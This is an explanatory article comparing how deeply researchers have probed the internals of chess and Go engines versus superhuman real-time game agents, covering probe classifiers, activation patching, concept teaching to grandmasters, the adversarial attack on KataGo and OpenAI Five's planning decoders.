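# Why superhuman real-time game agents were probed far less than chess and Go engines

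## The agents, the engines and what it means to probe them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a reward for results such as a win, and an algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used it to train neural networks that match or beat strong human players at games ranging from Go to motor racing. Some of these networks were first trained to imitate records of human play.

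Engines are programs that play or analyse chess or Go, usually by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Real-time agents play games whose state keeps changing while the network computes its next action, such as StarCraft II, Dota 2 or a racing simulator. Researchers have probed the engines in detail, meaning that they have examined what goes on inside them. They have found human chess concepts in the networks and taught grandmasters some concepts from the networks. The real-time agents received similar press coverage, but there are only a few studies of each, mostly by the companies that built them.

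### The engines

Later engines followed the design of AlphaGo, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of network. A policy network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move. A value network outputs one number, the expected result of the game. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) cautions that this number is the expected result if play continues under a particular move policy, which is narrower than a verdict on who will win.

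A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of continuations, with the policy network's probabilities as a guide to which branches deserve attention. When a simulated line reaches a position *s* at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores it by the rule

V(*s*) = (1 − λ) · v(*s*) + λ · z

where v(*s*) is the value network's output, z is the result of a quick playout from *s* to the end of the game, and λ sets the mix between them. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method, covers this design and also gives the score of AlphaGo's best-known match, 4–1 against Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, as Morris reported in *Google’s AlphaGo A.I. Retires After Dominating Humanity’s Best Players* (2017).

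AlphaZero, its successor, learned without human games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. A chess program had already beaten the human world champion in 1997, so DeepMind tested AlphaZero against the strongest conventional program. DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest.

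The other three engines come from outside DeepMind and have open weights, so anyone may download and run the trained networks. Leela Zero (Go) and Leela Chess Zero are open reproductions, which means they were trained independently using the published method of a closed system. The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017, with volunteers' computers supplying the training games, and Leela Chess Zero took the same approach to chess in 2018. David Wu's KataGo, from 2019, adds its own improvements to the AlphaZero method. The evidence for the strength of all three comes mostly from games against other programs.

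For every engine, "superhuman" describes the network and the search together. Silver and colleagues found that without any lookahead, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best earlier search programs, which were far below champion level. Later networks are much stronger on their own, but a study that probes only the network still examines only part of the engine.

### How strong the real-time agents were

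The word "superhuman" covers results of very unequal strength among real-time agents. Solo racing permits the strictest test. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) uses the term only for an agent that laps faster than the best of more than 130,000 human lap times. GT Sophy, which Sony AI built for the driving simulator Gran Turismo Sport, had earlier met a similar standard. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues report in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022) that it beat three leading drivers in time trials on three tracks. On the track where people came closest, its average lap about equalled the best single lap among more than 17,700 players.

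Racing in traffic was harder. Four GT Sophy cars lost 86–70 to a team of four top drivers in July 2021. Sony AI then enlarged the network and revised the training, and GT Sophy won the October rematch 104–52.

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match on a reduced version of the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the restrictions. The match used a pool of 17 heroes instead of the full game's 117 and left out items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written scripts handled matters such as the order of purchases. OpenAI then opened the agent to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting 3,140 abandoned games as wins, and 29 teams beat it.

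DeepMind trained FTW ("For the Win") to play Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Its human opponents were strong players but not champions. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports that FTW won more often than these players on maps new to both. Two professional games testers, who were free to talk to each other, practised for twelve hours against a fixed pair of agents and won only a quarter of their games. FTW's advantage came partly from faster reactions and better aim. It responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, while people took 559. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to roughly the human level, their win rate fell but stayed above that of the human players.

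"Superhuman" fits AlphaStar least well. In StarCraft II each player builds an economy and an army and tries to destroy the opponent's. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, entered DeepMind's agent on the game's official online ladder under an anonymous account. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with each of the three playable races and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. That leaves about one rated player in 500 at its level or better. The researchers also caution that anonymous ladder games do not measure how the agent would fare against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. (AlphaGo's record contains a 99.8% too, but there it is a win rate against other Go programs.)

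An earlier version had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that this version received everything visible on the map at once, while people must move a camera around it. MaNa later won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to move the camera and had trained for only seven days.

Agents for Atari console games, a line of work DeepMind started in 2013, have no single rating because the same method can outscore people at one game and fail at another. For the group as a whole, the results support at most a claim of top human level or better under stated conditions.

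### Weights, recurrent state and partial observability

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained neural network. Anyone who has them can run the network and inspect its internals, which is impossible with only recorded games. Players of the same design differ in their weights. AlphaZero used one architecture for three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

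Recurrent state is internal memory that a network carries from one decision to the next. In OpenAI Five, each of the five heroes runs on a copy of the same network, with the same 159 million or so weights, but each copy keeps its own recurrent state in a 4,096-unit LSTM (long short-term memory, a standard design for such memory). A Dota 2 game lasts about 20,000 decisions. To explain one action half an hour in, an investigator needs the state at that moment as well as the weights and the current input. The usual chess network computes its output afresh at each move from the position and, in AlphaZero's case, a few positions before it, with no recurrent state carried over.

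Partial observability means that a player sees only part of the game state. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. In StarCraft II, a "fog of war" hides the enemy's base until a unit scouts it, so a player may have to choose an army without knowing what it will face. AlphaStar's input lists only the units currently observable, and its designers added an LSTM to deal with the missing information.

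GT Sophy has little of either property. Wurman and colleagues describe a plain network of four hidden layers with 2,048 units each. Its input includes the exact position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars, both in front and behind.

| Program | Game | Maker and year | Network | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | DeepMind, 2016 | Convolutional, with search | Beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie |
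| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | DeepMind, 2017 | Residual convolutional, with search | Beat the strongest programs |
| Leela Zero | Go | Pascutto and volunteers, 2017 | Residual convolutional, with search | Superhuman |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | Volunteers, 2018 | Residual convolutional, later transformer, with search | Superhuman |
| KataGo | Go | Wu, 2019 | Residual convolutional, with search | Superhuman |
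| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | DeepMind, 2019 | Self-attention and LSTM | Grandmaster, above 99.8% of rated players |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | OpenAI, 2019 | LSTM | Beat the world champions, with 17 of 117 heroes |
| FTW | Quake III Capture the Flag | DeepMind, 2018 | Two-speed recurrent, with external memory | Higher win rate than strong players |
| GT Sophy | Gran Turismo Sport | Sony AI, 2022 | Four-layer feedforward | Superhuman solo laps; beat a team of top drivers |
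| Atari agents | Atari console games | DeepMind and others, from 2013 | Mostly convolutional | Varies by game |

### Five depths of study

Studies of these programs differ in how deeply they examine the programs' internals, and a simple chess position can illustrate the range. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and a rook far away on a2. White moves the rook to e8, which is checkmate because the rook attacks along the back row and Black's own pawns stop the king from leaving it. Suppose an engine's policy network gives this move a probability of 0.90.

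At depth 1, the investigator describes the network's behaviour without examining its internals. This means giving it many positions of this type and recording how often it prefers the mating move and where it fails. Ratings, replays and commentary by expert players also belong at this depth.

At depth 2 the investigator finds out which inputs matter. One way is to delete the pieces one at a time and measure how far the probability of the rook move falls. Deleting the pawn on f7, g7 or h7 lets the king escape, so the probability should drop, but it should barely change without the black rook on a2, because the mate still works. Other techniques calculate a similar ranking from the network's gradients and display it as a heat map on the board. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) associates such attribution methods with the question of why a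 model made a particular decision. These methods list the influential inputs but don't show what the network does with them.

At depth 3, the investigator reads facts from a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. The tool is a probe classifier, a small model trained to read one fact from those numbers, such as "the enemy king has no escape square". The investigator labels several thousand positions true or false, records one layer's activity for each, fits a logistic regression to most of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means that the layer carries the fact, or something correlated with it, in an easily readable form. Jaderberg and colleagues applied this method to FTW with 200 yes-or-no features, such as "Do I have the flag?"

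A probe classifier can succeed by using information that the network doesn't use to choose its move. Sharkey and colleagues make the general point that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. In the chess case, kings without an escape square may mostly be kings behind three unmoved pawns, so a classifier trained to detect trapped kings may have learned to detect the pawns instead.

Depth 4 is causal intervention: the investigator changes the internal activity and observes whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A common form is activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of the network into another. It calls for a second position, identical except that Black's h-pawn stands on h6. Now the king answers the check by stepping to h7, and the network, let us suppose, gives the rook move a probability of only 0.10. The investigator runs both positions,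 copies the activity of one suspected component from the second run into the first, and lets the rest of the computation finish. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.26, the patch accounts for

(0.90 − 0.26) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80

of the difference between the two positions. Patching an unrelated component should change almost nothing, which gives the experiment its control. A probe classifier alone cannot supply evidence of this kind, since it only reads the activity and leaves it as it was.

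Depth 5 means describing the algorithm or successfully teaching its content to people. For this position, the description might be that some components mark the squares the rook can reach, others mark the king's exits, and a later layer raises the probability of a check when no exit remains. Sharkey and colleagues divide such work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does and testing the proposal. They count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms allows people to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. To test teaching, the investigator extracts an idea from the network, shows people positions that contain it, and checks whether they then choose better moves in positions they have not seen. This is worth doing for ideas that the network has and people lack, not for a back-row mate, which every club player knows.

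The depths are ordered by how much a study establishes about the inside of a network, not by how useful the study is. A study can reach depth 5 by teaching without having located a component at depth 4. The practical requirements also rise with depth. Recorded games are enough for depth 1. Depth 2 normally requires a network that investigators can run on inputs they choose. Depths 3 and 4 require access to the network's internal activity, which in practice means having the weights or working with someone who has them.

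Studies of real-time agents cover many games and a fair variety of methods, but they seldom pass depth 3 on this scale, while work on chess and Go networks has reached depths 4 and 5. "Seldom" is a judgement about a scattered literature, not a count, so an exception or two would not overturn it. The possible reasons are that outsiders could not get the weights, retraining such agents cost too much, the games themselves make the networks harder to study, or few people wanted the answers.

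## What has been found inside chess and Go networks

### Human concepts in the networks

One of the earliest detailed studies of a chess network came from the company that built it. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in a network trained without human games. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. As insiders, they had AlphaZero's weights from successive stages of training. They did not release the weights or the recorded activity, writing that sharing them would be "technically infeasible at present", so outsiders cannot repeat the work on the same network.

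A concept, in this study, is a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. "Does the side to move have both its bishops?" returns 1 or 0, and a comparison of pawns returns the difference between the two sides. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, which has hand-written functions for material, king safety, mobility and other features of a position. The researchers wrote 116 more. For each concept and each layer of the network they trained a probe classifier, which computes w · z + b from the layer's activity z. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to make

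(w · z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

as small as possible on average, where c is the concept's true value. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the classifier has to rely on a small part of the activity. (For yes-or-no concepts, the output first passes through a logistic function.) The training positions, up to 100,000 per concept, came from human games, and the test used 30,000 others.

The researchers repeated this for all 20 layers and for networks saved at different points over a million training steps. They also ran the classifiers on the raw board input and on an untrained network, where scores were usually low. The higher scores from trained networks therefore reflect something the networks had learned, not just the power of the classifiers.

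For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, accuracy typically rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off. A separate analysis used the human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Material and space contributed measurably after 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces approached those that beginners learn.

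Kramnik reached a similar chronology by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he saw the other results. The version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games, which he attributed to the later version evaluating material better. He attributed much of the later improvement to king safety. His reading of the games agrees with the classifiers, and together they are better evidence than either would be alone.

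The human concepts cover only part of what the network computes. During training, Stockfish's measure of threats first became easier to read from AlphaZero, then harder as the network grew stronger. When the researchers broke the network's activity into components without using human labels, most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. Results from one network may not carry over to another with the same design. In a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four training runs gave about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two gave between 85% and 90% to a different one. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations, not causes, which places it at depth 3.

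University researchers outside DeepMind tried similar methods on other board games at about the same time. Nicholas Tomlin and colleagues took their concepts from human commentary on 10,000 Go games. They trained probe classifiers to predict from a network's activity whether the comment on a position mentioned a term such as "ko" or "atari". The probes worked best on the later layers. Comments are noisy labels, since a commentator may see an atari and not mention it, but with them researchers don't have to define every concept in code.

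Charles Lovering and colleagues studied AlphaZero-style agents for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They combined probe classifiers with behavioural tests, which present positions where the agent has to apply a concept to find the right move. Using both can reveal when an agent's network encodes a concept that the agent doesn't use in play. They also found that, during training, the search used concepts before the network had learned to encode them.

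### Causal interventions on chess and Go networks

McGrath and colleagues found 12 positions among their classifier's largest errors where it scored White's chances much higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, Black's queen could be recaptured in the middle of an exchange. They suggested that AlphaZero's network encodes a little look-ahead before any search begins, an idea that can only be tested properly by intervening on the network.

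Jenner, Kapur and colleagues ran that test on Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They were outsiders, nearly all at the University of California, Berkeley, and used the public weights. They switched off the search and studied the policy network alone, which plays far better than most amateurs but worse than the best humans. Their version of Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares at each of its 15 layers. This lets researchers change only the activity for one square at one layer.

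The experiment needs pairs of boards that differ in a detail that only a strong player would notice. Jenner and colleagues generated them automatically, with the help of a much weaker network of 390,000 parameters (Leela has 109 million):

1. Start with a puzzle that Leela solves and the weak network does not. Leela must give at least 50% probability to each winning move, and the weak network at most 10%.
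2. Make a few hundred altered boards. Each alteration adds a pawn, removes a pawn or moves one other piece, and illegal positions drop out.
3. Keep the alterations that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10%.
4. Discard those that also lower the weak network's opinion of that move by more than a small amount. In such cases the reason is usually obvious, for example a new pawn that attacks the square where the piece would land. Discard also those that make the position much better, since they tend to work by offering a bigger prize elsewhere, such as an undefended queen.
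5. From what remains, choose the alteration that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

The researchers then patch activity from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original, one square at one layer at a time, and record how far the log odds of the right move fall. (The log odds of a probability p are log[p / (1 − p)].)

In one of the puzzles, White plays a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move. In the early layers, patching has the largest effect on h6, the square where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it has the largest effect on h4, where the rook has not yet arrived, and in the late layers on g6, the destination of the move Leela is about to make. The pattern held across 22,500 puzzles. At layer 10, patching the destination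 of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55.

They also found a route by which this information reaches the present move. A transformer's attention heads carry information between positions, which here are squares on the board. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero, one of roughly 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, cutting the relevant heads' connections from that move's destination lowered the log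 odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

The study's best-known number is the 92% accuracy with which a probe classifier, given the destination of the first move, predicted the third move on puzzles held back from its training. The same kind of classifier reached 15% on an untrained copy of Leela, so the information comes from what the network learned. The evidence that Leela uses this information comes from the patching, not the classifier. The 92% applies to difficult puzzles that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was nearly forced, so it doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. Without a predictable reply, there would often be no single third move to predict.

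The puzzle selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, and they do not describe its algorithm exactly.

In Go, outsiders applied activation patching to Leela Zero in 2023, again with public weights. They chose the ladder, a chase in which every move threatens capture and the fleeing stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge and die. If one of the defender's stones already stands in the path, they escape. A single distant stone therefore reverses the value of starting the chase. (KataGo would have been a poorer subject, because it receives information about ladders as part of its input.)

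The researchers built 50 pairs of boards, with and without such a stone. Leela Zero typically gave the ladder move a probability of 39.7% when the path was clear and 3.4% when it was blocked. The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The researchers then copied activity from the blocked boards into runs on the clear ones. Copying a single channel in the first five layers reproduced 79.9% of the difference in log probability between the two boards, while the next most important channel reproduced 15.7%. Information in this network can travel only two points per layer in any direction, so the channel responds to the distant stone almost as early as it could.

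This channel is one part of a ladder calculation. Its activity hardly changed when the investigators moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder on the board. The channel serves only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, and the other directions appear to have similar channels. The investigators had much less success tracing how the channel gets its information. A set of 154 contributing parts recovered only 31.5% of the ladder effect.

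Reading Leela Zero's weights showed that it computes the value of passing mainly from numbers stored along the top edge of the board, with a smaller contribution from the third row from the bottom. The researchers predicted that attractive moves on that row would make a pass more likely. They tested a board in four rotations, which are equivalent under the rules of Go, and the pass probability was two to three times as high in the predicted rotation as in the others. The board was artificial and the effect has little bearing on play, but the researchers had used the network's internals to predict behaviour that ordinary testing would probably have missed.

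### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Intervening successfully on a network does not give people its knowledge of chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas that grandmasters did not already have and teach those ideas to them. The team, mainly from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, had insider access to AlphaZero.

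They represent a concept as a vector v, a direction in the network's activity. Candidates come from AlphaZero's search, which chooses one continuation from a position and rejects others. If z⁺ₜ is the activity after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activity at the same point in a rejected line, the method finds the v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

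The method looks for the simplest direction along which the chosen plan scores at least as high as the rejected one at every step. A second version reverses the inequality to find concepts that the chosen plan avoids.

Most of the candidate concepts are useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions. The researchers trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training on a concept's own positions worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

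The second filter tested for novelty. It kept vectors that could be rebuilt more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, and removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. This measure of novelty is geometric, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept that passes may still be closely related to ideas players know.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally they attempted new puzzles built on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Altogether they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the study phase and 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.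 Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then moved it back to e3. The advanced pawn exposes Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later, even though the extra bishop move looks like a waste of time. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was unfamiliar.

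With only four participants, the result is what Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The study phase may have made the players more willing to choose strange moves in general, so they could have improved without learning any particular concept. The researchers think this is less likely with players who constantly look for unobvious ideas. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because it had no comparison group that studied random positions, as the experiment with AI students did. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), adds that the method looks only for sparse linear vectors and explains each plan by a single concept, even where several may be involved.

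### Later findings about look-ahead and playing strength

Jenner and colleagues had followed one line of play as far as the third move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined the fifth and seventh moves in the same public network and found weaker evidence of look-ahead. A probe classifier predicted the seventh move's destination with low accuracy, though better than on an untrained network. Cruz also built 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. When he disturbed the squares belonging to one line, the network often switched to the other, which suggests that it represents more than one continuation at a time.

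His results also narrow the original finding. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer 12 head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out was the most important head in puzzles where the opponent captures on the first move's destination and the third move goes elsewhere. It mattered less in the other groups, and in two of them no single head had a strong effect. Leela appears to use different components for different tactical patterns.

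The puzzles that Leela gets wrong are a more serious qualification. Jenner and colleagues had reasonably left these out because they needed a known correct line to look for. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined them by passing the activity from each layer through Leela's final output stage, which shows what move the network would choose if its computation ended at that layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle or late layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the same kind of criteria that gave 23,601 solved ones. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

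The look-ahead mechanism also worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's destination had the same kind of effect as before, and a probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, Leela's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than after the chosen move. The final layers still tended to replace sacrifices and other forcing moves with quiet ones.

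Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they took a Stockfish concept such as king safety, calculated how much each legal move m changes it (Δcₘ), and weighted the changes by the probability πₗ(m) that layer l gives to each move:

Δcₗ = Σₘ πₗ(m) · Δcₘ.

Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, and late layers gave more weight to the player's own safety. The researchers then shifted the activity shortly before the output to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures.

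The intervention shows that the preference affects Leela's choices. It is weaker evidence that the preference explains the forgetting, because the same shift also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Bolder play helps with puzzles in general, because so many of them require a sacrifice. The look-ahead finding is more secure. A component can compute the right continuation and influence the output even when the network chooses the wrong move. With enough search, the full engine solves the forgotten puzzles.

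Components can also change in importance when the weights stay fixed. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, worked with Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as part of its input. Maia-3 is not superhuman, but it allows an experiment that Leela does not: the investigator can raise the playing level without retraining anything. Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500, recorded the effect on a given move, and calculated the average depth of the computation as

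Σₗ l · mₗ / Σₗ mₗ,

where mₗ is the total effect of the heads in layer l.

In a network of eight layers, the average depth for moves that attack the king and queen at once increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers as the rating rose. Quiet moves and blunders shifted as well, so the change was not specific to tactics. One early head kept a roughly constant effect while later heads grew in importance. Mapping the network only at a low rating would therefore miss much of what it uses at a high one.

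These studies divide unexpectedly by access to weights. Insiders worked at depth 3 and on teaching, while outsiders carried out all five sets of causal interventions, four of them on Leela networks.

| Study | Network | Depth | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero (chess) | 3 | Insiders |
| Tomlin and colleagues | Two Go networks | 3 | Outsiders |
| Lovering and colleagues | AlphaZero-style Hex agents | 1 and 3 | Outsiders |
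| Jenner and colleagues | Leela Chess Zero | 3 and 4 | Outsiders |
| Ladder study | Leela Zero (Go) | 4 | Outsiders |
| Schut and colleagues | AlphaZero (chess) | 5, by teaching | Insiders |
| Cruz | Leela Chess Zero | 3 and 4 | Outsider |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Leela Chess Zero | 3 and 4 | Outsiders |
| Litman | Maia-3 (chess, imitates humans) | 4 | Outsider |

### The attack on KataGo

Public weights also let outsiders search for ways to beat an engine. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained agents, called adversarial policies, solely to defeat KataGo. Their adversary eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at search settings that make KataGo superhuman, although the adversary does not play Go well by ordinary standards. In the main attack, the adversary surrounds a large ring of KataGo's stones, and KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late to prevent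 capture. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer, and it also works to some extent against Leela Zero.

It is uncertain why KataGo misjudges the ring. In Go, a group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. One hypothesis is that the network counts eyes by passing partial counts along a chain of connected stones. In a closed ring, the same count could travel round and inflate the total, making a doomed group look permanently safe. The network may instead miscount liberties, the empty points next to a group. The eye hypothesis fits how several independently trained engines evaluate such positions, but that is evidence from depth 1. Showing that the network contains the faulty count would require intervening on its activity.

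None of the studies in the table revealed this weakness. Most of them concerned chess, and the ladder study examined a different skill in a different network, so the failure is only weak evidence against their methods. It does show that researchers can understand a few components of a network well and still miss a weakness like this one. Wang and colleagues found it by playing against the engine, without an explanation of its internals.

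KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a transformer in place of the usual convolutional network. Some defences withstood the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all the defended agents.

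## What has been found inside real-time game agents

The teams that built OpenAI Five, FTW and GT Sophy decoded facts from the networks' activity and measured which inputs mattered, but their studies describe no causal interventions like those on Leela. Outside researchers mainly studied agents for Atari games and small StarCraft II tasks, which they could train themselves.

### OpenAI Five

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 40 minutes on average, and OpenAI Five plays it one elementary action at a time. Designers of agents for long tasks sometimes add subroutines that cover many steps, such as "go to this place", but OpenAI did not. During training, corrections to the network ran back through only 16 decisions, or 2.1 seconds of play. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) looked for signs that the network had learned to plan anyway. Two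 of the three researchers worked at OpenAI, and they could examine versions of the agent from throughout training.

They began with the network's embeddings, the lists of learned numbers that represent each item, hero and ability. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers chose pairs of actions that have similar functions in the game and followed their similarity over time. At the start, these pairs were no more alike than any others. They stood out after about 5,000 training steps and levelled off at around 30,000, while the average over all pairs stayed near 0.03. The network had evidently learned which actions are nearly interchangeable. Since the researchers drew up the list of pairs in advance, the result doesn't reveal how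 many other similarities the network missed or what false ones it learned. It belongs roughly at depth 3, although it concerns fixed learned numbers and not activity during a game.

Raiman and colleagues looked for plans in the recurrent state of each hero's LSTM. They trained small multi-layer networks called hidden state decoders, which are in effect probe classifiers, to predict future events from this state. The events included the team destroying a tower, the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings, and the hero reaching a certain part of the map.

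Labelling the training data was difficult, because OpenAI trained the agent on slices of 256 decisions, about 34 seconds of play, without waiting for games to finish. A tower might fall after the slice had ended. The researchers therefore defined the label at each step from the label at the next:

y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t).

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ = 1 − 1/900. An event T steps ahead has a label of γ^T, which approaches zero as T grows. According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames per second, so it makes 7.5 decisions a second. The label is therefore about 0.78 for a tower that will fall in 30 seconds, 0.61 for one that will fall in 60 seconds, and 0.47 for one that will fall in 90 seconds.

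At the end of a slice there is no next label, so the decoder's prediction takes its place. Suppose a slice ends 40 seconds before a tower falls and the decoder correctly outputs 0.72. The label at the beginning of that slice becomes 0.72 × γ²⁵⁶, or about 0.54, even though the training data doesn't include the tower's fall. For quantities that accumulate, such as gold and kills, the researchers replaced the maximum with a sum, y_t = γ · y_{t+1} + x_t.

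Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games the agent played against itself. They converted each output to a yes or no using a threshold they had set on 4,000 other games. They measured recall, the share of actual events that the decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best about 10,000 versions into training, while predictions of enemy objectives kept improving until the last version, number 56,000.

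They also recorded the earliest moment at which a decoder correctly predicted each event, which came earlier as training went on. From these results and the games against OG, they concluded that the agent plans objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead (the abstract has "minutes"). Because the record includes only predictions that came true, it shows how early a correct prediction can appear, but not how often predictions made 90 seconds ahead are correct.

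In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to complete it. By then the decoders were also predicting an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend it. In another example, a decoder predicted a hero's death as opponents closed in, and the prediction faded as the hero escaped.

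Successful predictions do not prove that the agent has a plan. Suppose five heroes stand beside a damaged tower with no defender nearby. A spectator could predict the tower's fall from the heroes' positions, and the LSTM state probably contains those positions too. The prediction would work equally well if each hero only picked the best next action at each moment. The decoders also predict enemy objectives, and an enemy attack cannot be part of the defending team's plan. The prediction that disappeared when a defender arrived could reflect an abandoned plan or an updated forecast.

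The decoders may also do some of the forecasting themselves, since a network with several layers can combine facts that the agent never combines. Decoders trained directly on the game observations would have shown how much the LSTM state adds, but Raiman and colleagues report no such comparison. The improvement over training is better evidence that the agent learned something relevant, but stronger teams may also be easier to predict because they pursue objectives more consistently.

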